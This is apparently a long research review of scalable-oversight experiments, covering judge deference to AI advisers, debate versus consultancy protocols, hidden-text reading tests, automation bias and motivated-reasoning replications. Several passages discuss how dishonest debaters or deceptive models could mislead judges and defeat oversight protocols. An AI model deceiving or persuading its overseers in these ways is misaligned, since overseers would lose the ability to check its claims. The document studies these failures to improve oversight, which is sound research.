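The close match on the exam questions is partly luck. The example assumes that people can tell exactly which answers they know, and that the model does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't. But people and models tend to find some of the same questions hard, so the model would probably get fewer than 32 of the unknown ones right. The message counts also have another explanation. Hard questions would lead to both long conversations and wrong answers even if every message helped. So deference could account for Bowman's result on the exam questions,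 but the reanalysis doesn't prove it did.

If it did, the result tells us little about overseeing stronger models. A person who follows this strategy beats the model only on questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. If the person knows a share *q* of the answers, the model scores *m*, and the two are unrelated, the lead over the model is

*q*(1 − *m*)

With *q* at 43%, the lead falls from 18 points to 11 when the model scores 75%, to 4 when it scores 90%, and to 1 when it scores 98%. It disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The person still accepts every error the model makes on the remaining questions. With a model that scores 90%, that is about six errors in 100 questions, all of the kind oversight is supposed to catch.

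### Contract law, surgery and Lojban

The obvious remedy is to ask about things judges don't know. Recchia and colleagues did this in two experiments, using questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They took the law and surgery questions from textbooks and study guides, keeping the correct answer and one wrong one. For the first experiment's Lojban questions, a program generated random grammatical sentences and shuffled the words to make the false options. A parser then confirmed that only the original version of each sentence was grammatical. Few domains have ground truth that is so certain and easy to establish, and hardly anyone has prior beliefs about Lojban grammar.

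The researchers also chose fields based on the AI's accuracy. They tested GPT-3.5 on various fields and picked four in which it was right about 75% of the time, then assembled 48 questions in each so that it was right on exactly 36. This kept the model useful but fallible, and equally accurate in every field.

The first experiment had 192 participants, recruited online. Each answered four questions, one from each field. The model had answered three of them correctly when asked directly and had got the fourth wrong. Participants answered each question alone, then talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without outside sources, and answered again. The instructions included a note that the assistant was usually but not always right, and the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful.

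People scored 55% on their own, only just better than guessing between two options, so their prior knowledge helped little in these domains. With the model they scored 71%, a gain of 16 points by the usual standard of improvement over unaided judges. The model alone scored 75%, a statistically significant difference from the 71% people scored with it, so a participant who copied its original answers would have done better.

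Across all participants, the model had answered 192 questions wrong and 576 right. People reached the correct answer on 72 of the questions it got wrong, but to score 71% overall, they must have gone wrong on about 100 of those it got right. Departing from the model's answers therefore lowered their accuracy.

The earlier formula for separating skill (*s*) from belief (*k*) also applies to these figures if we treat the AI's answer as the favoured side. People were right about 82% of the time when the model was right and 38% when it was wrong. In log-odds, these are 1.5 and −0.5, so *s* is 0.5 and *k* is 1.0. Trust in the model influenced the verdicts about twice as much as everything that helped people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

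Even that *s* is too high. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer, so agreeing with it was enough. In 12 more, people had made a slip, looked the answer up, known it already or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people drew out a contradiction, combined what they learned from several questions, or both. That is a modest success rate out of 192, and some of those people will have been lucky. Recchia and colleagues also point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong, or one that deceives competently.

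Half the participants read two short arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer, before talking to the model, so their task was close to a one-round debate. These participants scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the planned tests found no reliable improvement. They did move less towards the model's original answer, and they were more accurate than the others when that answer was wrong.

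Seeing a case for the other side may have helped people spot errors, or it may only have made them more sceptical of the model in general. A planned test of whether the arguments made people better at separating right answers from wrong ones found no effect, which favours general scepticism. On the other hand, general scepticism should have cost accuracy where the model was right, and the researchers saw no such loss. The benefit came from an exploratory analysis with one such question per person, so I would want to see it repeated before choosing between these — 

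ideally with more than one wrong answer per person.

*The second experiment* addressed the most obvious objections to the first, in which online participants spent a median of seven minutes on each question and could consult only the model. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks at $17.50 per question. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, revised it after reading an answer written by GPT-4, and gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time, and the participants knew that the answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

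Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one item, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. According to GPT-4, the first means crying and the second screaming, and its top suggestion was to look up *klaku*.

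The guidance did not help, as people who had it scored 73% and people without it scored 74%. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. The difference vanished in the second wave of 39, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for the most correct answers. The guidance may have failed partly because it was poor. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions, and 55% of those it had labelled high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

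More worryingly, people in both groups were surer of GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong, and the bonus in the second wave did not prevent this. Their written explanations suggest why. Many took the absence of contradicting information as support for the AI. One participant, struggling with a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

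Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and the explanations support them, but it is hard to say how much of the rise was unreasonable. A search that finds no contradiction is good evidence for an answer if it would probably have found one if the answer were wrong, and weak evidence otherwise. People without legal or medical training may have misjudged which kind of search they had done. The web pages on these twelve questions might also have misled even people who had not seen GPT-4's answer. Still, people moved less towards the AI's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

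Comparing them with people who researched the same questions without the AI's answer would help to settle this, but the researchers recruited only ten such people and did not assign them at random. These ten averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points in this group, compared with 6 among people with the AI's answer and guidance and 4 among people with the answer alone.

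A four-point spread is smaller than luck alone would produce. If each person had an independent 74% chance of being right on each of the 48 questions, the scores would spread by about six points. The smaller spread suggests that people were giving much the same answers to the same questions, as they would if most of them were following the same adviser. Ten people are too few to establish this, but if it is true, oversight skill would be hard to measure, because good and bad researchers become hard to tell apart once both have seen an answer from an AI they trust.

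An unfamiliar domain is therefore only a partial solution. Judges who know nothing about Lojban still have opinions about GPT-4, and without knowledge to weigh against those opinions, they can base their verdicts on them. As the authors stress, the two experiments are limited evidence about oversight in general. They tested simple protocols on two-option questions, did not test multi-round debate, and used lay judges, although experts might have found the errors more easily.

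### How typical these results are

Research on people working with AI had already found a similar pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

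People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Losses were also typical when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as judges do in most oversight experiments. Tasks that involved creating something showed an average gain, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

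In one of these studies, by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. The hotel review figures are almost the same as those from Recchia's first experiment, where people scored 55% alone and 71% with a model that scored 75%.

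Judges are best at telling when an AI is wrong in subjects they know, but their own knowledge also raises their scores most in those subjects. Choosing a domain they don't know may therefore remove some of their skill along with their knowledge. The meta-analysis can't show how much, because its experiments differed in many other ways and most used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers.

The overall pattern has held up with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and code 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons allowed the second calculation. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no reliable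 effect. This is ambiguous for oversight, since an explanation can help people check an answer or simply persuade them to accept it. Vaccaro et al. treat such comparisons as exploratory, and their own checks of the agents' work covered only 30 papers at each stage.

### Deference when judges know little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it persists with new AI tools, and its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. Several experiments from 2026 show how it affects people's answers when the AI is wrong.

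*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested participants on small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. These details are about as obscure as Lojban grammar. Online text rarely mentions them, and the study's model almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

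In the first of five studies, people without AI said "I don't know" 36% of the time. When they could ask the AI, this fell to 6%. In a later study, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Offering 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one raised accuracy with the AI to 17%. With these incentives, people asked for advice slightly less often, but they still almost never said "I don't know".

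The participants had no way of knowing that the AI's advice was usually wrong, so its errors don't show, as Marcoccia and colleagues argue, that relying on the AI can't be sensible delegation. Someone whose chatbot is right about most things could reasonably expect it to be right about films, and several leading models did answer many of these questions correctly. The experiments are stronger evidence that people rely on trust in the AI when they lack knowledge than that such trust is foolish. They also suggest that an "I don't know" option would easily improve oversight tests by showing whether judges have any basis for a verdict, which a forced choice between two answers hides.

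*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn to distrust a bad adviser. The researchers wrote 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and people answered 49% of them correctly. In the first experiment, each participant discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer. That answer was correct in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, GPT-4.5 always argued against the participant's first answer, on a question where the participant had felt very unsure.

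After four correct conversations, the AI persuaded people over 95% of the time. After four wrong ones, it still persuaded them 61% of the time, compared with the roughly 40% of people this unsure who would be expected to switch by chance. It was no more persuasive when arguing for the truth (76%) than for a falsehood (82%), and the difference was small enough to be chance. Accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after. If judges are no more likely to accept a true argument than a false one, their oversight skill on those questions is close to zero, even if they listen carefully.

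Later experiments varied the feedback. People who learned the correct answers went on to follow a helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they had learned nothing useful about which model to trust. (These rates are lower than in the first experiment, probably because some of the later experiments ended on a question that people had felt sure about.) By revealing the answers, Bowman therefore gave participants the one thing that seems to make trust accurate. The benefit was small, however, as their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second half of the questions.

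Not all of this is strictly deference. The instructions in the first experiment referred only to "an advisor", so some people may not have realized they were talking to a machine. In another experiment, a conversation persuaded people much more than a bare statement of which answer the AI recommended. Jones and colleagues were therefore measuring how much a fluent argument sways people as well as how much its source does. An oversight experiment needs to separate the two, because a judge who is taken in by a bad argument needs different help from one who never reads it.

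Judges may also defer to an AI when they have all the knowledge they need. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempt people into a quick wrong answer but require no specialist knowledge. The researchers secretly controlled whether the AI assistant was right. People were 25 percentage points more accurate than those with no assistant when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Payment and feedback on each puzzle improved performance, but accuracy still depended on whether the assistant was right. Choosing questions that judges could work out for themselves therefore doesn't guarantee that they will.

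People who trusted AI more followed the assistant more, as did people who enjoyed effortful thinking less. Trust can therefore distort comparisons between groups of judges just as political views can, and which group does better will depend on how often the AI is right.

### Baselines for knowledge and for trust

As Carro and colleagues note, comparing judges' assisted answers with their unaided ones controls for what they already know. It doesn't control for how much they trust the AI. In Recchia's first experiment, people gained 16 points over their unaided answers but still did worse than the model they were supposed to check. An experiment therefore needs the model's accuracy as a second baseline. A third would be the score each judge would get by keeping their own answer when sure and copying the model otherwise. Experimenters can calculate this from the answers and confidence ratings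 the judge gives beforehand.

Another approach is to design the task so that deferring to the AI doesn't raise the judge's score. In ordinary consultancy, blind agreement scores no better than chance. In a debate between two copies of the same model, trusting the AI gives the judge no reason to prefer either side. Both designs also provide as many cases in which the AI is wrong as cases in which it is right.

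However, they also remove a pressure that real overseers will face. Recchia and colleagues point out that people who supervise a capable system will often know or be able to guess its answer. Suppose a judge must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says that it shares its developers' goals. The judge knows the model's answer and may be inclined to believe it because the model is right about so much else. A debate that works well when judges don't know the model's own answer might fail here. Recchia and colleagues suggest testing this by showing judges that answer before starting the debate or other protocol. They also recommend open consultancy as a baseline, since it preserves the judge's justified belief that the adviser is usually right. At the time of writing, they knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy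 with a frontier model as the adviser.

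## Tests that hide the source text from the judge

A judge who has never studied Lojban can still look it up, or ask an AI that seems to know it. Hiding the source text leaves the judge with less information. Two debaters read a short story that the judge never sees. The judge gets a question about the story, two possible answers and whatever the debaters write. Debaters could make up scenes, so software verifies their quotations, and the judge can be sure only of those.

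### Science fiction as neutral ground

Most of these experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the reading test that Bowman's participants took with five minutes per story. For this test, 22 writers read whole articles and wrote ten four-option questions about each. One group of people then read the text without a time limit, answered each question, and reported whether it had a single clear answer. For each question, a second group had the text for 40 seconds and then 5 more seconds to choose an answer. A question counted as hard if most of theFsecond group got it wrong, and about half of the final 6,737 questions were hard. Writers earned a bonus for hard questions, which encouraged them to invent false answers that would tempt someone who had only skimmed. The majority vote of three new readers who took their time matched the answer key on 89%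 of the hard questions.

These questions therefore come with known answers and plausible falsehoods, two of Irving and Askell's nine criteria. QuALITY includes articles from the magazine *Slate* as well as fiction, and one sample question has answer options about evangelical Christians preaching the end of the world. Michael and colleagues kept only the science fiction, most of it published between the 1950s and the 1970s, as did the later debate study by Khan and colleagues. No party or church has a position on what happens in these stories, and judges are unlikely to have read them. In the earlier model, the belief term *k* should therefore be close to zero.

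A judge without the story can still guess. One question in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) asks what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The true answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the false one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters, who don't appear in the story. The writer defending the false answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, which appeals to what readers expect of adventure stories. Wording can also influence a guess, because a detail as oddly specific as bounty hunters will make some judges distrust the answer and others believe it.

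Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that people who saw the question and the two answers, but not the story, chose correctly 60% of the time, ten points above chance. This estimate is rough because it comes from 480 judgments on only 24 questions. The AI judges scored 48% without the story, so they were not recalling it from their training data. The stories are freely available online, so experimenters need to check for recall again with each new model they use as a judge.

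A judge's guesses can also lead to wrong verdicts during a debate. Michael and colleagues attributed 29% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, or about seven of 24, at least partly to a dishonest debater who played on the judge's false intuition. Their judges also had to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so it helped to know how people write test questions. These are all prior beliefs, even though they don't involve politics or loyalty, and an experimenter who assumes a 50% starting point will count some of their effect as oversight skill.

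### Early experiments with human debaters

The first tests found no benefit from debate, but they only partly hid the story. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, let 194 online workers search the full text for 90 seconds. The workers alternated between three versions of the task. On the largest group of questions, they scored 68% with the story alone, 73% when they also had short extracts supporting each answer, and 72% when they had the extracts and a written argument for each answer. The extracts helped, but the arguments added nothing. Of 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 had ignored the arguments or given up on them as misleading.

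One possible reason was that the two arguments did not respond to each other. In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues therefore added counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges with the story and the extracts were right 75% of the time. Those who also saw arguments were right 73% of the time after the first round and 72% after the counter-arguments, but the difference was not significant. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges were better off abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges abstained more, but they still answered wrongly in 13% to 14% of cases, whether or not they had seen arguments.

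Michael and colleagues suspected that judges who could skim the story had paid little attention to the debaters. In their 2023 experiment, judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, but could ask questions and continue for as long as they wanted. Most of the debaters came from a university debating team. Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies, although an average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. This was the first clear success for debate on a realistic reading task. The researchers had also changed the debaters, the length of the debates and the judge's role, so the result doesn't show that hiding the story caused the success.

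The judges' confidence tells a less encouraging story than their accuracy. Each judge gave a probability *p* to the correct answer and received a score of

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. The average was −0.89 for human debate but −1.24 for human consultancy, so judges in consultancies would have done better by giving up immediately. Part of the loss came from the charge for extra rounds and part from judges being too sure of wrong answers.

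GPT-4 also served as debater and adviser in the same experiment. Judges were right 78% of the time with AI debate and 80% with AI consultancy, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Because GPT-4 was so poor at finding evidence, the experiment provides little evidence about how well people judge a good AI debate.

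### What judges gain from quotations and arguments

Khan and colleagues produced much better AI debates in 2024. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. The human results for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments by 21 people on 47 questions.

| | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
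| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more (estimate) |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The question-only column makes these results easier to interpret than the earlier ones. People's 12-point lead over the AI judges in debate may not all reflect better judging, because they also led by 12 points before reading any argument. On the log-odds scale, their lead grew from about 0.5 to 0.8, so more than half of it seems to have existed before the debate began, though the two figures come from different sets of questions.

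AI judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, because the debater with the true answer gained more, but they became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging for debate as a training method, since developers would reward debaters for winning. But these models had already been trained to be honest, and Khan and colleagues warn that deceptive models might behave differently.

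It is less clear that judges were following the arguments. Khan and colleagues tested AI judges with quotations alone, arguments alone and both together. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because the debater with the false answer could use them to explain the evidence away. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. This fits the 2022 result, where extracts from the story helped people and arguments did not.

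More rounds of argument didn't help the AI judges either, and human judges did no better when they could question the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) offers a closer comparison, with debaters trained to win. In its "double consultancy", the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither adviser replies to the other.

| | One adviser | Two advisers, no replies | Debate |
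|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, almost all of debate's advantage over a single adviser came from hearing both sides. On the harder ones, replies may account for 3.7 points of the 9-point advantage. These experiments therefore provide little evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They mainly show that judges do well when two opponents each search a long text for the best evidence.

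A hidden-text score also depends on how well the debaters search the text. In Khan's experiment, 67% of the human judges' wrong verdicts in debates involved poor use of evidence by the honest debater, who often failed to quote a passage that would have settled the question. Judges are not at fault for missing a passage they were never shown, so two laboratories that want to compare their judges need to use the same transcripts.

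### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024 whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, only the debaters saw a source article. In five others, on subjects including mathematics, logic and science, judges and debaters had the same text, and in the last they also saw the same pictures. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. Each judge also answered the questions without a debate.

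When the article was hidden, debate beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which did about as well without it. But all the judges did best when they could read the article, so debate only partly made up for the missing text.

Without a hidden article, most of the benefit disappeared. GPT-3.5 judged significantly better with debate than alone (*p* = 0.037), but Gemini 1.0 Pro did not (*p* = 0.1). Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Debate still beat consultancy on these questions, but half the consultants were arguing for a false answer, which makes consultancy easy to beat. Comparing debate only with consultancy would therefore have shown a benefit in both settings.

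Khan and colleagues had the same problem in pilot tests. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, and on nine of them it did worse than when it answered alone. Claude 2 gained nothing from judging debates between GPT-4 models on general exam questions. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge with some knowledge of the subject can ignore the debaters, whereas a judge without the story has to rely on them. Debaters also tended to concede when told to defend a false answer in mathematics or science, but they could usually find a quotation to support a false reading of a story. These are good practical reasons for using hidden stories, but they also mean that researchers chose this design partly because debate worked there and not elsewhere. The design's many successes are therefore weaker evidence for debate in general than they appear.

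In 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* again used fully visible problems, with newer models. There were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the problem and a proposed solution and had to say whether the solution was correct. In the debate condition, a critic first said whether it agreed with the solution and why, for example by giving an input on which the program would fail.

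| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Judge checked claims (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
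| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In every pairing, the debaters solved more problems than the judge and were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so neither fact predicted where debate would help. In the three pairings where it did help, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge worked through the critic's claims before accepting them. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of checking it. The last column shows how often judges did their own checking in the transcripts the researchers reviewed, counting only correct verdicts.

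The scores alone don't prove that checking made the difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, and a judge that copied a better critic would have done just as well. In the other two, copying would not have helped, because the critic had nothing to add. The successful pairings had both a judge that checked and a better critic, and the other two had neither, so these five pairings can't show which mattered. The transcripts are the best evidence that the successful judges did more than defer. A test that settled the question would pair a strong critic with a judge that doesn't check, and would include enough critic errors to reveal copying.

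The size of the benefit also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, which was still significant. Replies again made almost no difference. When the judge saw only the proposed solution and the critic's first statement, 94% to 99% of its verdicts in the successful pairings matched its verdicts after a full debate. For labelling answers, a single independent critique was as useful as a full debate and took less compute, but the experiment did not test whether longer debates would help in training.

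For comparison, Carro and colleagues used human judges, and their debaters had no private document, only more knowledge of the subject than the judges. Accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, but was close to 50% after consultancy. Confusion alone could have raised accuracy only to 50%, so the judges must have learned something from the debates. Results for AI judges were mixed. Without beliefs assigned beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant.

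### Access to information or a gap in ability

In a hidden-text test, the judge lacks information but can usually understand it once a debater supplies it. Khan's AI judges went from 48% to 92.5% when they were allowed to read the story, so their difficulty was almost entirely lack of access. Following a proof that one could never have written is a different kind of difficulty, because seeing every line doesn't much help a judge who can't follow the argument. Kenton and colleagues object to relying on hidden texts for this reason, and Khan and colleagues list the same limitation in their own work.

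Kenton's transcripts include examples of this failure. The researchers read 12 debates on logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the exact flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge had not used it. Better access to information would not have helped, because the judge already had everything it needed.

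These tests also have a weakness in their reliance on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues admit that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. Some real disputes have similar evidence that can be checked, such as a program to run or a published measurement. But a model may know something from patterns across millions of examples and have no passage to cite. Michael and colleagues mention expert intuition as a similar case. A protocol that works with quotations may fail for such knowledge, even if the judge reasons as well as the debaters.

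The poor results on visible problems may partly reflect the judges Kenton used, rather than a general failure of debate when there is a gap in ability. The judges were AI models that had probably had far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, and the researchers suspect that this favoured direct answering. Some judges also knew enough to do well alone, which left little room for improvement. The 2026 study found clear gains with everything visible, so a weaker judge can benefit from a stronger critic, at least on problems where it can check a specific objection. For example, a counterexample to a program is easy to test even for someone who could not have found it. The experiments on code and puzzles leave open whether equally checkable objections exist for a research plan or a long-term forecast.

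A supervisor's lack of information is also part of the oversight problem. An AI system may have read a whole codebase or thousands of papers that its supervisor will never open. Michael and colleagues defend hiding the text because it forces the judge to depend on more knowledgeable debaters, as a future supervisor might have to.

The best argument for hidden texts, however, is that they make the gap measurable. An experimenter can test the same judge with no text and with the full text, and then calculate how much of the difference a protocol recovers:

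share recovered = (score with protocol − score without text) / (score with text − score without text)

Khan and colleagues found that debate recovered about 60% of the gap for their strongest AI judge. This figure can't be calculated when the gap is in general ability, because nobody can give a person a stronger model's reasoning ability and test them again. Carro and colleagues had to rely on benchmark rankings to show that their debater was more capable than their AI judges, which they acknowledge is a limited measure. The correct answers are also more certain for a story, since several people can read the whole text and agree on what happened. On a problem beyond human ability, the experimenter may be no better able than the judge to tell which answer is correct.

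Because the amount of hidden information stays fixed, researchers can also use these tests to study judges' ability by changing only the judge. Kenton's weakest judge model gained nothing from the kind of debates that helped the stronger ones, and in Khan's tests stronger judges recovered a larger share of the gap. These comparisons show how well different judges weigh evidence that someone else has selected, but not how they would cope with debaters whose reasoning they can't follow, because almost any careful reader can answer these questions with the story in hand. Testing that would require questions that remain hard when nothing is hidden. Kenton and colleagues took a step in this direction by using graduate-level science questions both with and without an expert's explanation that only the debaters could see. Running the same judges on both versions would show how much of a protocol's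 success depends on the hidden explanation.

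## Political identity and reasoning about evidence

Kenton's science questions, with and without a hidden explanation, isolate one feature of a test by changing only that feature. Psychologists have studied political identity in the same way. They give people a reasoning problem with a definite answer, change only its topic, and see who does worse.

### One table, two subjects

In the best-known experiment, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study. For some participants, the study was a trial of a cream for skin rashes. For others, it compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. With the figures that *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* uses to illustrate the task, the gun version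 looks like this:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column, which gives the answer. Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75%) and in 107 of the 128 without one (84%), so crime was less likely to rise in cities with a ban. Most people take one of two shortcuts. They notice either that crime rose in most cities with a ban (223 against 75) or that it rose in more cities with a ban than without one (223 against 107). Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would wrongly suggest that the ban increased crime.

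Swapping the two column headings reverses the correct answer without changing the arithmetic. The researchers used this to make four versions, in which the correct answer was that the cream helps, that the cream harms, that the ban reduces crime or that the ban increases crime. Each participant saw one version. Participants also answered nine word problems that measured their numeracy, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

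Overall, 59% of participants got the table wrong, which is worse than guessing, because the shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. In the skin-cream versions, even people in the top half for numeracy were right only 48% of the time, but those who solved seven or more of the word problems were right 75% of the time. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did about equally well.

In the gun versions, being good with numbers seemed to make people read the table in a more partisan way. Kahan and colleagues used a regression to compare equally numerate partisans and found that those whose side the table supported were more likely to read it correctly than those whose side it contradicted. The gap was 25 percentage points among people who got three word problems right and 45 points among people who got seven right.

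The gap grew because numeracy helped much more when the correct answer was welcome. In that case, highly numerate conservatives did 21 points better than less numerate ones, and highly numerate liberals did 32 points better. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the advantages were only 3 and 11 points. Kahan and colleagues suggest that numerate people accept the shortcut's answer if they like it and do the calculation if they don't. People with poor numeracy may be just as keen to reject an unwelcome answer, but they can't find the calculation that would let them do so.

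This is a case of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. Kahan and colleagues think the motive is to stay in good standing with one's own group. An ordinary voter who is wrong about gun laws suffers nothing for it, since one person's opinion doesn't change policy, but a voter who disagrees with friends and colleagues may lose their trust. On this account, partisan reasoning is sensible for each person but bad for everyone together.

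The experiment's estimates were imprecise. The difference between the two partisan gaps was 20 points, give or take 16, so numeracy might have widened the gap by as little as 4 points or as much as 36. The margin of error was 16 points on the 3-point advantage and 20 points on the 11-point advantage. The experiment could therefore have missed a substantial benefit of numeracy when the correct answer was unwelcome.

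### What the replications found

Later experiments usually confirmed that people read the table better when it supports their side, but usually did not find that numeracy increases this bias. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) got this mixed result early on, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*. Kahan objected in an email to them, reprinted in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that their study differed from his in its size and in how widely its participants varied in numeracy and ideology. His objection was fair, because the disputed effect is a difference between two differences. Detecting it takes many more people than detecting either difference alone, and a sample with few highly numerate partisans can hardly detect it at all. The same caution applies to *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, which found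 no extra polarization among numerate people but recruited fewer participants than planned, 746 in all.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed their replication to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original authors had agreed that it was representative enough. They kept the original numbers in the table and added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation to gun control. People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. More numerate people did better, by practically the same amount whether the result was welcome or not (regression slopes of 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, people below the median in numeracy were 19 points worse with unwelcome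 results and people above it only 2 points worse. This is the opposite of the pattern Kahan reported, but the difference was not significant. Taxation was the only topic where the pattern was in the same direction as Kahan's, and it was not significant either.

Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team, in Australia, that had replicated the numeracy effect before them, six that had failed to, and three that had mixed results. Given the size and quality of their own sample, the numeracy effect is probably absent or much smaller than Kahan estimated. The effect of political side is well established, though 9 points is much less than 25 or 45.

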